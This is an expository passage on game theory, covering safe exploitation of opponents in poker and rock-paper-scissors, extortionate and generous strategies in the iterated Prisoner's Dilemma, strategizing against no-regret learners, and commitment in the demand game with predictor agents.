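You choose at random in round 1, and the opponent plays rock. A third of the time you play paper and win a point. You then feel free to risk it by playing paper again, but the opponent plays scissors, so you finish with 0. A third of the time you draw, have nothing to risk, and choose at random again, which leaves you with 0 on average. The remaining third of the time you lose a point, choose at random in round 2, and finish with −1 on average. Your expected total is −1/3.

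Good and bad luck don't cancel out here, because the opponent can take back your lucky wins but you can't recover your unlucky losses. RWYWE avoids this because a rock in round 1 adds 0 to *k* whether you won, drew or lost.

### When parts of the game are hidden

In poker you can't compute the update as directly, because you see what the opponent did with the cards it held but not what it would have done with others. For games that reveal the opponent's cards at the end of the hand, Jeary and Turrini's version uses the payoff you would have expected against the most damaging strategy consistent with the play you saw, so it can undercount your gifts but never overcount them.

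The original algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the larger forms of poker. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace *v* with the worst-case payoff of whatever approximate equilibrium strategy you start from. The guarantee is then only that trying to exploit your opponent won't leave you with less than that payoff. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that the traditional standard is too strict, because in complex games a player's strategy may be exploitable even when the player isn't trying to exploit anyone.

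### Accepting a limited risk

RWYWE can't start exploiting an opponent until they make a real mistake. Many players would rather accept a small risk from the start, and a *restricted Nash response* gains the most for that risk. You play your equilibrium strategy for a modified game in which the opponent must follow your model of their play with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play whatever hurts you most. With *p* at 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and with *p* at 1 it is a best response to the model.

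In plain rock-paper-scissors, with a model that says "always rock", the results are as follows:

| *p* | Your strategy | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Equal chances | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy gets two thirds of the possible gain with a third of the risk. It drops scissors, which loses to rock, but keeps some rock as protection against an opponent who switches to scissors. A cruder compromise, playing paper two thirds of the time and choosing at random otherwise, also earns 2/3 against rock but loses 2/3 against scissors.

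Ganzfried (2022) notes in *Safe Equilibrium* that a restricted Nash response is the same as the best ε-safe reply to the model, for some ε, so it solves the same problem as step 1 of RWYWE. But RWYWE's allowance comes from the opponent's mistakes, while someone who plays a restricted Nash response chooses to accept the risk, and so can end up below the value of the game.

### Certified exploits

You can't tell directly from *p* how much you stand to lose. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, describe a program that computes each strategy's worst case before playing it. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a frequency as a weakness only when it falls outside the equilibrium range by more than the margin of error, and it assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It computes restricted responses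 to the resulting model of the opponent for several values of *p*, then calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against each. Li and Huang call this amount the strategy's certificate. The program plays a strategy only if its certificate is within a budget that the user sets.

A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but it can't push its expected loss over the budget, even if the opponent knows the strategy. This guarantee is weaker than RWYWE's because the budget applies to every hand. The main experiments allowed an expected loss of 0.15 chips per hand, or 120 chips over 800 hands.

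Those experiments used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, with 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the rest deviated slightly from equilibrium in every situation. In the last fifth of the 800 hands, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand over the value of the game. A rival program that switched to a full best response only after proof of profit gained 0.034. A player who knew each opponent's exact strategy could have gained 1.169, so the program captured about 18% of the possible gain.

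Mixing equilibrium play with a full best response, like the cruder compromise above, gained slightly more (0.227), but its worst strategy would have lost 2.04 chips per hand to a perfect opponent, nearly 14 times the budget. The comparison with an ordinary restricted response at a fixed *p* of 0.5 is closer. It gained 0.193 and also happened to stay within the budget, so most of the benefit seems to come from the restricted response itself. The certificate still matters because fixing *p* doesn't guarantee staying within the budget, and in a smaller test with *p* at 0.7, the fixed version went over.

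Li and Huang also tested an opponent that feigned weakness. It showed a strong bias until the program departed from equilibrium, then played the best response to whatever the program did. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand. Without a budget, the same program lost 1.25, and more than 3 on some hands. Across the 36,000 hands they checked against adaptive opponents in three small games, Li and Huang found no loss beyond what the certificates allowed.

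The program often couldn't gather enough evidence to act. It departed from equilibrium against only 1 of the 12 subtly biased opponents in 800 hands, against 5 in 2,400 hands, and against 7 in 5,000. In a somewhat larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth about 1.3 chips per hand, because the situation in which they blundered rarely came up. You can look for such mistakes by steering play towards them, but doing so also departs from equilibrium. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) handles this by holding exploratory strategies to the same worst-case limit as all the others.

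### Why the guarantee fails in bargaining

In a zero-sum game, the value of the game is a good baseline because an opponent who plays well won't let you have more than you can guarantee yourself. When both players can lose together, you may be able to guarantee yourself far less than you could get from a sensible opponent.

Ganzfried's *safe equilibrium* is an attempt to extend safety to such games. It assumes that, with some probability ε, the opponent does whatever hurts you most, and otherwise plays a best response. He points out that an opponent who looks irrational may have a different view of the payoffs, or be playing a different equilibrium. One of his examples is a game of Chicken in which both drivers get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If ε is below 0.1, you can swerve 90% of the time, as in the ordinary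 mixed equilibrium. If it is above 0.1, you should always swerve, which guarantees you at least −1. But if you always swerve, an opponent who only wants the highest payoff can go straight and get 1, leaving you with −1.

The demand game is worse because the guarantee is only 0. No demand can earn you less than that, so every demand is safe. If you ran RWYWE with a floor of 0, it would never rule out a demand, and you would always play the best response to your model. Against a 9-bot, you would demand 1 every round. Your *k* would rise by 1 each time, so by this measure you would be getting steadily further ahead, even though you were getting only a tenth of the pie.

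Raising the floor to a fair share of 5 doesn't fix this, because then no strategy is safe. An opponent who always demands 10 holds you to 0 whatever you do. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, let a player set both its confidence in a prediction and the risk it will tolerate. That can help in games where a wrong prediction could push you below your guarantee, but in the demand game you can't go below it.

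The risk in the demand game is a missed agreement. If you demand 5 and the other player demands 9, you lose the 1 you could have had, and the other player loses 9. An opponent in rock-paper-scissors has an incentive to inflict your worst case because it wins whatever you lose. But an opponent who blocks a deal in the demand game also gets nothing, so whether to hold out for 5 depends on whether your refusal would change the other player's demand.

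*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) defines safety by the opponent's incentives. It calls an algorithm non-exploitable if an opponent has no incentive to use a strategy that holds the algorithm's payoff at or below a fair value. The paper's algorithm adapts to several classes of opponent, but switches to a policy that enforces the fair outcome when it finds evidence of exploitation. This gives a self-interested opponent a reason to demand less, but it wouldn't change the behavior of a 9-bot, which always demands 9.

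## Extortion and the exploitation of learners in repeated games

If an opponent keeps adjusting its play to raise its payoff, you can steer it by controlling which moves raise that payoff. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how much control a player can have when two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma indefinitely. A player who remembers only the last round can force a fixed linear relation between the two average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson called such strategies *zero-determinant* because the strategies set a determinant in the payoff formula to zero.

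An *extortionate* strategy is a zero-determinant strategy that enforces the relation

own payoff − 1 = χ × (other player's payoff − 1)

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. Mutual defection pays 1, so each side of the equation measures a player's surplus over mutual defection. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three points of surplus for every point the other player gains.

### How the extortioner enforces its share

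The strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round. Here is an example that Press and Dyson give for χ = 3:

| Last round (extortioner, other) | Extortioner's surplus | Other's surplus | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × other's | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
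| Cooperate, defect | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the last column, divide the fourth column by 26, and add 1 if the extortioner cooperated in the last round. After mutual cooperation, for example, the chance is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. (A larger divisor would also work, as would a smaller one down to 13, below which one of the chances would be negative.)

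*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that this enforces the relation. Each entry in the fourth column, divided by 26, is the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating from one round to the next. That chance stays between 0 and 1, so over a long match the changes must average to zero. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means the extortioner's average surplus is three times the other player's.

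This proof makes no assumptions about how the other player chooses, so the relation holds even if that player remembers the last thousand rounds or changes its strategy every few moves.

The other player controls only the size of the surplus. It does best by cooperating in every round, and the extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the other player 21/11, or about 1.91. With χ = 5, these averages are 3.94 and 1.59. As χ grows, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 4.33 but the other player's approaches 1, so the other player's incentive to cooperate disappears. With χ = 1 the relation is fair, and tit-for-tat is one of the strategies that enforce it.

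Press and Dyson also simulated an opponent that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own payoff. With χ = 5, the opponent always ended up giving the extortioner the maximum payoff, but they had no proof that this must happen.

Like a yielder facing a 9-bot, the opponent gets more than it could guarantee itself but much less than a fair share, which here is the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation.

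### When the other player won't adapt

An extortioner can enforce a ratio between the players' gains without being able to guarantee itself a gain. Against DefectBot, it soon defects and never cooperates again, so both players get 1. The extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is still three times its opponent's, because both gains are zero.

Refusing to cooperate lowers the other player's payoff by about 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing can benefit the other player if the extortioner is watching and might lower χ. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching, refusing only lowers both payoffs. Press and Dyson therefore advise an extortioner to stop watching an opponent that adapts without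 considering who it is facing, but to keep watching one that has a theory of mind, meaning it can recognize that the extortioner might respond.

Extortion isn't the best way to exploit CooperateBot, since always defecting earns 5. The extortioner cooperates some of the time because an adaptive opponent needs a reason to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues point out that once the opponent has learned to cooperate in every round, the extortioner is tempted to switch to constant defection, which earns more. But the opponent then no longer has any reason to cooperate, so the extortioner has to stick with extortion to keep its gains.

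Two extortioners gain nothing from each other. If each enforces a surplus three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero. They eventually reach mutual defection and stay there.

### Extortioners in evolving populations

This weakness matters in a population where successful strategies spread, because a strategy that spreads will meet itself more often. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a zero-determinant strategy that holds any opponent to exactly 2 points a round. They matched it against Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The zero-determinant player averages about 2.45 against Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match between them. But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two zero-determinant players get 2 each. Pavlov took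 over from every starting mix Adami and Hintze tried. Extortionate strategies do even worse against each other, getting 1 each.

A zero-determinant player could avoid this by recognising other zero-determinant players and cooperating with them, as CliqueBot does with its own copies. Adami and Hintze calculated that such players would displace constant defectors if they started as more than 20% of the population. But they expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents can evolve to imitate the mark that the players use to recognise each other.

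Extortion can survive in very small populations, where outscoring a neighbour matters more than scoring well. Hilbe and colleagues found that Pavlov outperforms an extortioner in direct competition in populations of more than 1 + χ members. In larger populations, extortioners mostly broke up groups of constant defectors, which let cooperative strategies in.

Extortioners did much better when they belonged to one population and their victims to another, as with a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners never had to play other extortioners. The population that evolved more slowly evolved to extort the faster one. In one simulation, the slower side got more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting quickly helped the microbes at first, but it also let the hosts shape what the microbes adapted to.

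Within a single population, the strategies that prosper are *generous* ones. A generous zero-determinant strategy applies the same kind of relation to losses, measured from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection:

3 − own payoff = χ × (3 − other player's payoff)

With χ above 1, any departure from full cooperation lowers the generous player's payoff more than the other player's. If χ is 3 and the opponent always defects, the generous player gets about 0.69, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself. The defector gets about 2.23, but would have earned 3 by cooperating.

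In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that natural selection favours moderately generous strategies in all but the smallest populations, even though these strategies never win a match and so look easy to exploit. In a population of 100, under weak selection, no other strategy has an evolutionary advantage over a generous one whose χ is between 1 and about 2. Their simulated populations moved from extortion to generosity. When they allowed every strategy that remembers one round, the population spent more than 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

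Generous players do well here because they get 3 from each other, while a defector who joins them gets less. We can infer little from this about a single encounter with a stranger. A player who meets only a constant defector gains nothing from being generous.

### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested these strategies on 60 students from a first-year biology course in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against one of four programs, without knowing that it was a program or how long the game would last. Two programs were extortionate, with χ at 3 and 1.5, and two were generous, with the same factors applied to losses. Against all four, a student would have earned the most money by cooperating in every round.

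| Program | Students | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced, as they must in theory, but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. Including a €10 fee for showing up, students averaged €17.65 against strong extortion and €26.78 against strong generosity, or about 13 and 28 cents a round without the fee.

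Students who cooperated less gave up some of their own earnings to punish the program. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10% less cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion didn't cooperate at all, compared with 1 in 30 of those facing a generous program. More than half of all participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

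The students may also have had too little time to learn that cooperating earned them more, since the extortionate programs' moves were partly random. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the generous programs were just as random and offered similar incentives, yet students learned to cooperate with them.

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these explanations with 256 students in China. They used the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs, varied the length of the game between 60 and 500 rounds, and told only half the students that they were playing a computer. Students who weren't told rewarded generosity more than extortion in both short and long games. When students were told, the two programs earned about the same in 60-round games.

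Extortion scored higher than generosity only with both changes together. When people played 500 rounds knowing their opponent was a computer, the extortionate program averaged 2.943 points per round and the generous one 2.263. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.127, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

This fits Press and Dyson's account of refusal quite well. Holding out against a person might change their behaviour, and might also be satisfying. There is less reason to hold out against a machine, at least after a few hundred rounds of seeing how it plays. But Wang and colleagues told students only that their opponent was a computer, and left open whether people would give in faster if they knew its strategy was fixed.

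People also try extortion. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that it worked only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse. Unequal power seems to help the extortioner. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where participants could be replaced, 13 of the more powerful players extorted their partners and earned 27.1 cents a round, while the 16 who didn't earned 22.1 cents. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents.

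### Regret and the no-regret buyer

Press and Dyson's adaptive opponent adjusts a whole strategy in light of its long-run payoff. Many learning algorithms do something simpler, which is to compare individual actions while treating the other side's past moves as given. The usual measure of their success is *regret*. If the opponent played *a*₁, *a*₂, … and the learner played *b*₁, *b*₂, …, then

regret = max over *b* of Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *b*) − Σ *u*(*aₜ*, *bₜ*)

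where *u* is the learner's payoff and each sum runs over all the rounds. In words, regret is how much more the learner would have earned by playing its best single action throughout, had the opponent's moves stayed the same. A *no-regret* algorithm keeps its expected regret small enough that the average per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on.

An extortioner can't lead such a learner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against any fixed sequence of moves, defection would have earned the learner at least 1 point more in every round where it cooperated. The learner therefore ends up defecting almost always, and both players get about 1 point per round. The learner avoids extortion because it ignores how its moves affect the extortioner's later ones, but for the same reason it can't sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat.

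In other games, a no-regret learner can be easy to exploit. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) studied a seller who offers one item in each round to a buyer whose value for it changes at random. They looked at buyers with *mean-based* algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Several standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights and EXP3.

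In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The average value is 1/2, and the most a seller can earn from a fixed price is 1/4 per round, or 150 over 600 rounds. Suppose the seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A buyer who bids 0 gets nothing and pays nothing. A buyer who bids 1 gets the item for free in each of the first 300 rounds and pays 1 for it in each round after that. The buyer keeps a separate running total for each value.

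- When the item is worth 1/4, bidding 1 gains the buyer 1/4 each time in the free rounds and loses 3/4 each time afterwards. The total reaches zero around round 400, and the buyer stops bidding.
- When it is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains 1/2 each time and then loses 1/2 each time. The total stays above zero until the very end, so the buyer spends the second half of the game paying double what the item is worth.
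- When it is worth 1, the buyer never loses by bidding, and bids 1 throughout.

From round 301 to round 400 the seller earns 1 per round, and after that it earns 1 in half the rounds. Its revenue is 100 + 100 = 200, a third more than from a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues show that with a longer menu of bids, the seller can take almost the full 300 that the items are worth to the buyer. The seller doesn't have to watch the buyer or know how the values are distributed, and can set all the terms in advance.

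Refusing to bid more than the item is worth helps the buyer, but the seller can still earn 175 with another auction in the same example. Braverman and colleagues also argue that such a buyer is not obviously irrational. We know the price increase is permanent because we know how the example works, but the buyer can't tell whether it is permanent or temporary.

### Swap regret and the payoff from open commitment

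The buyer who pays 1 for an item worth 1/2 has no regret when the game ends, because bidding 0 throughout would also have earned nothing. *Swap regret* is a stricter measure that would detect the mistake. For each action, it measures how much the learner would have gained by replacing that action with another in every round where the learner played it. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm keeps this gain small in the same sense.

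*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a small game to show the difference. One player, the *optimizer*, knows how the learner learns and plans around it. The optimizer chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. The optimizer's payoff comes first in each pair, and 0.01 stands for a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
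|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Suppose the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, starting with Left. The optimizer plays Top for 50 rounds and then Bottom for 50. Left leads with 0.5 after the first half, but one round of Bottom lowers it to −0.5. The learner then switches to Right, whose total is 0. Middle is now the best reply to Bottom, but it lost 50 points in the first half and can't catch up before the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right for the last 49 rounds, and the optimizer earns 2 in each, for a total of 98.

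The learner finishes with −0.5 points. Playing Middle or Right in every round would have earned 0, so its regret is half a point. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have earned 49 more points, so its swap regret is nearly half a point per round.

The optimizer's trick earns it nearly 1 per round, more than it could earn by openly committing to a fixed mixture of Top and Bottom. Suppose it announces such a mixture and the learner plays a best response. If the optimizer plays Bottom with probability above one half, the learner plays Middle and the optimizer gets −2. With any other mixture, the optimizer gets at most 0. The most a player can earn by committing in this way is called its *Stackelberg value*, which here is 0.

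Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimizer can get at least approximately its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner by playing close to the mixture it would have announced and waiting. They also prove that, in the long run, it can't get more than this from a learner with no swap regret. In the rounds where such a learner played some action *b*, the frequencies of the optimizer's moves form a mixture. The learner would have gained almost nothing by swapping *b* for another action, so *b* is close to a best response to that mixture. The optimizer therefore earned about as much in those rounds as it would have by announcing the mixture, which is at most the Stackelberg value. The same is true of every other action the learner played.

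In zero-sum games and games where the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning is enough to stop an optimizer from beating its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. It is not always enough in other games. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an optimizer can gain that much.

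Braverman and colleagues protect their buyer in a similar way, with an improved algorithm that also makes sure the buyer wouldn't have done better by playing as if the item were worth less. In the example, the buyer who values the item at 1/2 would then copy the one who values it at 1/4 and stop bidding around round 400. Against such a buyer, the seller can earn no more than it would by charging its best fixed price.

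### Recent work on learners that resist manipulation

A learner is *non-manipulable* if an optimizer gains nothing in the long run by changing its play over time instead of committing to one fixed mixed strategy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the protection that low swap regret provides can take effect very slowly, so an optimizer may still profit in a match of ordinary length. Games with private information or several stages require conditions stronger than low swap regret.

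Budgets add a further difficulty, for example when a bidder in an advertising auction can run out of money. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) presents an algorithm that is non-manipulable in that setting. With several learners, even the benchmark, the optimizer's Stackelberg value, is uncertain. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which an optimizer facing two no-regret learners gets less than that value. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) therefore defines non-manipulability for a group of learners jointly. The aim is to steer play towards outcomes where the learners are in equilibrium with one another, given a fixed mixed strategy for the optimizer.

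A learner can also defend itself by keeping its payoffs private. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, considered an optimizer that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. If the optimizer knows only that the learner uses a no-regret algorithm, it can't reliably lead the learner to the Stackelberg outcome. If it also knows that the learner uses one of certain algorithms, it can work out the payoffs from the learner's behaviour and then steer the learner.

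None of these defences stops an opponent from committing to a greedy demand, because a non-manipulable learner still lets the optimizer get whatever it could by committing openly. In the demand game, that is nearly everything. If the optimizer demands 9 in every round, a learner with no swap regret soon settles on demanding 1, just as a yielder would.

The optimizer can only do this if it stops adapting. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that when both players use no-swap-regret algorithms, either one can secure its Stackelberg value by abandoning its algorithm while the other keeps learning. In the demand game, each player would like to be the one who stops adapting, but if both stop and keep demanding 9, both get nothing.

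## Why a stubborn demand can beat accurate prediction

A learner gives in to a demand of 9 only after seeing it for many rounds, but an agent that can predict its opponent gives in the first time. Soares and Fallenstein describe a single round of the demand game, which they take from Vladimir Slepnev, between a person and an updateless agent that can simulate the person completely. The person doesn't know how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. The person reasons that the agent will foresee a demand of 9 and write 1, so 9 is safe. The person writes 9, and the agent writes 1, as the person expected.

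Soares and Fallenstein analyse a version of the agent that searches for proofs. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst, looking for a choice that provably leads to each one. Because the person is going to write 9, no choice leads to a payoff above 1. The agent then finds a proof that writing 1 gets it 1, and writes 1. This is correct if the person's 9 is fixed. But the person, the weaker reasoner, gets nine times as much, and Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

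This can work even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the agent foresees a 9 with probability *q* and writes 1, and otherwise writes 5. The person then earns 9*q* on average by writing 9 and 5 by writing 5, so 9 is better when *q* is above 5/9, or about 56%. In the smaller version discussed in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, where the numbers run from 0 to 3, the threshold is one half.

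Readers of that post pointed out that the result would be the same if one player wrote a number, showed it to the other and left the room. Another reader objected that the person is also a predictor, because they correctly guessed that the agent would write 1. That is true, and the person's choice of 9 depends on that guess. The agent has to work through all of the person's reasoning, but the person only needs to know that the agent answers a 9 with a 1. If the agent answered with a 5, both would get nothing, and a person who knew this in advance would write 5.

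An updateless agent might seem well placed to refuse, because it chooses policies instead of single acts. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with a blackmail case. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly has a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if the agent is sure to pay. An agent that takes the release as given will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million, so the researcher blackmails it. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher won't release the virus.

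The same reasoning would favour answering every 9 with a 5 if the person's number depended on the agent's policy. But this person never examined the policy and wrote 9 because of hearsay about powerful predictors. Answering with a 5 would lose the agent 1 without changing the 9. It might change the hearsay and therefore what other people write later, but the agent in this example plays only once.

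### The "stupid winner"

This worry predates Slepnev's game. In 2009, members of an online forum who were developing alternatives to causal decision theory discussed a contest in which the host has built two programs and you supply a third. The host's programs follow *timeless decision theory*, an early logical decision theory, and they read your program's code before the contest starts. The host then picks two of the three programs at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, without telling either which opponent it has. Each program gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

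Suppose you supply a causal program, which will defect. Each of the host's two timeless programs is equally likely to face yours or the other timeless program, which will make the same choice. Each would therefore earn 2.5 on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so both cooperate, and your program gets 6 whenever it plays. If you supply a third timeless program instead, all three cooperate, and yours gets 5. The less sophisticated program does better, so even a designer who believes in timeless decision theory should submit it. Participants in the discussion called this the problem of "stupid winners".

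One suggestion was that decisions have a *logical order* that can differ from their order in time. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B comes first, because B can treat A's move as a reply to its own, while A has to take B's move as given. Coming first helps in Chicken and the demand game, but it hurts in rock-paper-scissors, where nobody wants to be predictable, and sometimes in haggling, where a buyer who is unsure of the market price may want the seller to name a price first.

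Extra computing power can hurt an agent, even though the agent could leave some of it unused. Leaving it unused helps only if the other side can tell that the agent isn't trying to predict them. If both sides prefer to go first, both have a reason not to predict the other, but they can't both go first. Some participants thought this suggested that neither would, although they couldn't say what would happen instead.

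Others asked where the stubborn player came from. A piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it does come first, but it will also defect whenever defecting is a disaster. It is much less clear that the cardboard came first if somebody wrote "defect" on it because they expected the other players to cooperate, as a designer might build a 9-bot to play against people who yield.

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, listed a closely related problem among those he couldn't solve. His theory could handle an opponent whose choice depends only on yours, and two similar agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can expect the other to reason the same way. The difficulty arises when each agent wants its choice to depend on *how* the other's choice depends on its own. Each then needs to know the other's policy before it can work out its own, and this regress has no obvious end unless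 the situation is symmetrical. Bargaining is often asymmetrical, and even when it is symmetrical, both players may demand 9.

### Yielders and 9-bots in a population

*Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* sets the demand game in a population whose agents meet at random. Agents with higher payoffs leave more descendants, who play as their parents did. At first everyone is a yielder and gets 5 in every meeting, and then some 9-bots arrive.

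Let *y* be the fraction of yielders. A yielder gets 5 from another yielder and 1 from a 9-bot. A 9-bot gets 9 from a yielder and nothing from another 9-bot. Their average payoffs are

yielder: 5*y* + 1(1 − *y*) = 1 + 4*y*

9-bot: 9*y* + 0(1 − *y*) = 9*y*

When nearly everyone is a yielder, a 9-bot gets almost 9 and a yielder almost 5, so the 9-bots spread. They keep spreading until the share of yielders, *y*, falls to 1/5, where 9*y* equals 1 + 4*y*. Below that, 9-bots meet each other so often that yielders do better. The population therefore settles at 20% yielders and 80% 9-bots, and everyone averages 9 × 0.2 = 1.8.

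At that point, 4% of meetings are between two yielders and 32% are between a yielder and a 9-bot. In both cases, the players divide the full 10. The other 64% are between two 9-bots, who get nothing. Giving in to a 9-bot leaves a yielder with 4 less than an even split would. It also helps 9-bots spread, and most of the loss comes from 9-bots meeting each other.

Each yielder chose the best response in every meeting, but as a policy for the whole population, yielding reduced the average payoff from 5 to 1.8. Several readers of the fable noted that refusers, agents who always name 5, would have avoided this loss. A 9-bot among refusers gets nothing from anyone and dies out.

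But a population of yielders can't easily turn into a population of refusers. When 9-bots make up 80% of the population, a lone refuser gets 5 from each yielder and nothing from the 9-bots, for an average of 1, while everyone else averages 1.8. Yielders also free-ride on refusers, who keep the 9-bots out. In a population of refusers and yielders with very few 9-bots, a 9-bot averages 9*y* and everyone else averages about 5, so 9-bots can't spread if the yielders' share, *y*, is less than 5/9. (The same threshold applies to the person facing an imperfect predictor, because in both cases demanding 9 has to succeed more than five times in nine to beat a safe 5.) Yet yielders do slightly better than refusers whenever a few 9-bots appear, because they get 1 from each 9-bot and refusers get 0. Repeated small invasions would therefore increase the yielders' share towards the point where 9-bots can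 spread.

Later in the fable, a yielder called Funk-tunul is born when 9-bots already make up 80% of the population. She still names 1 when she meets a 9-bot, but she tells other yielders that she will name 9, and they give in. She averages 9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, or 44% more than everyone else. Her descendants copy her, except that they name 5 with each other. Once there are enough of them, they wonder whether to stop giving in to the 9-bots.

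Davis admits in a note that he was hand-waving at this point, because his model didn't support what happens in the story. Defying the 9-bots always lowers the descendants' payoff, by 1 for each 9-bot they meet. One reader suggested that the descendants should care about how fast they grow compared with the 9-bots. Suppose the population is 10% old yielders, 10% descendants and 80% 9-bots. If the descendants give in, they average 2.2 and the 9-bots 1.8. If they refuse, they average 1.4, but the 9-bots get only 0.9. Refusing therefore raises the descendants' growth from about 1.2 times that of the 9-bots to nearly 1.6 times. But any one descendant would still gain by giving in while the rest refused.

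Other readers doubted that the story had much to do with rival decision theories. Funk-tunul profits because she announces her number first and the others believe her, and an ordinary causal reasoner could have thought of doing the same. This objection seems right about the first part of the story, but it doesn't explain what the yielders would do once they had all thought of this tactic, since the advantage goes to whichever of them commits first.

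### Binding oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why a bargainer can gain by giving up options. One of his examples is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he won't go above $16,000. Just saying so is unconvincing, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer can get that price by showing the seller the bet.

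The bet works because the seller learns about it. If the buyer couldn't prove he had made it, he would give up his room to compromise and gain nothing. In the predictor's demand game, the person needs neither a bet nor an announcement, because the agent can predict that the person won't demand 5. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* connected this to Schelling, saying that being predictable lets the person make a binding commitment. Another reader replied that the person has only made a move, not a commitment. The payoffs are the same under both descriptions, at least when the predictor is sure of its prediction.

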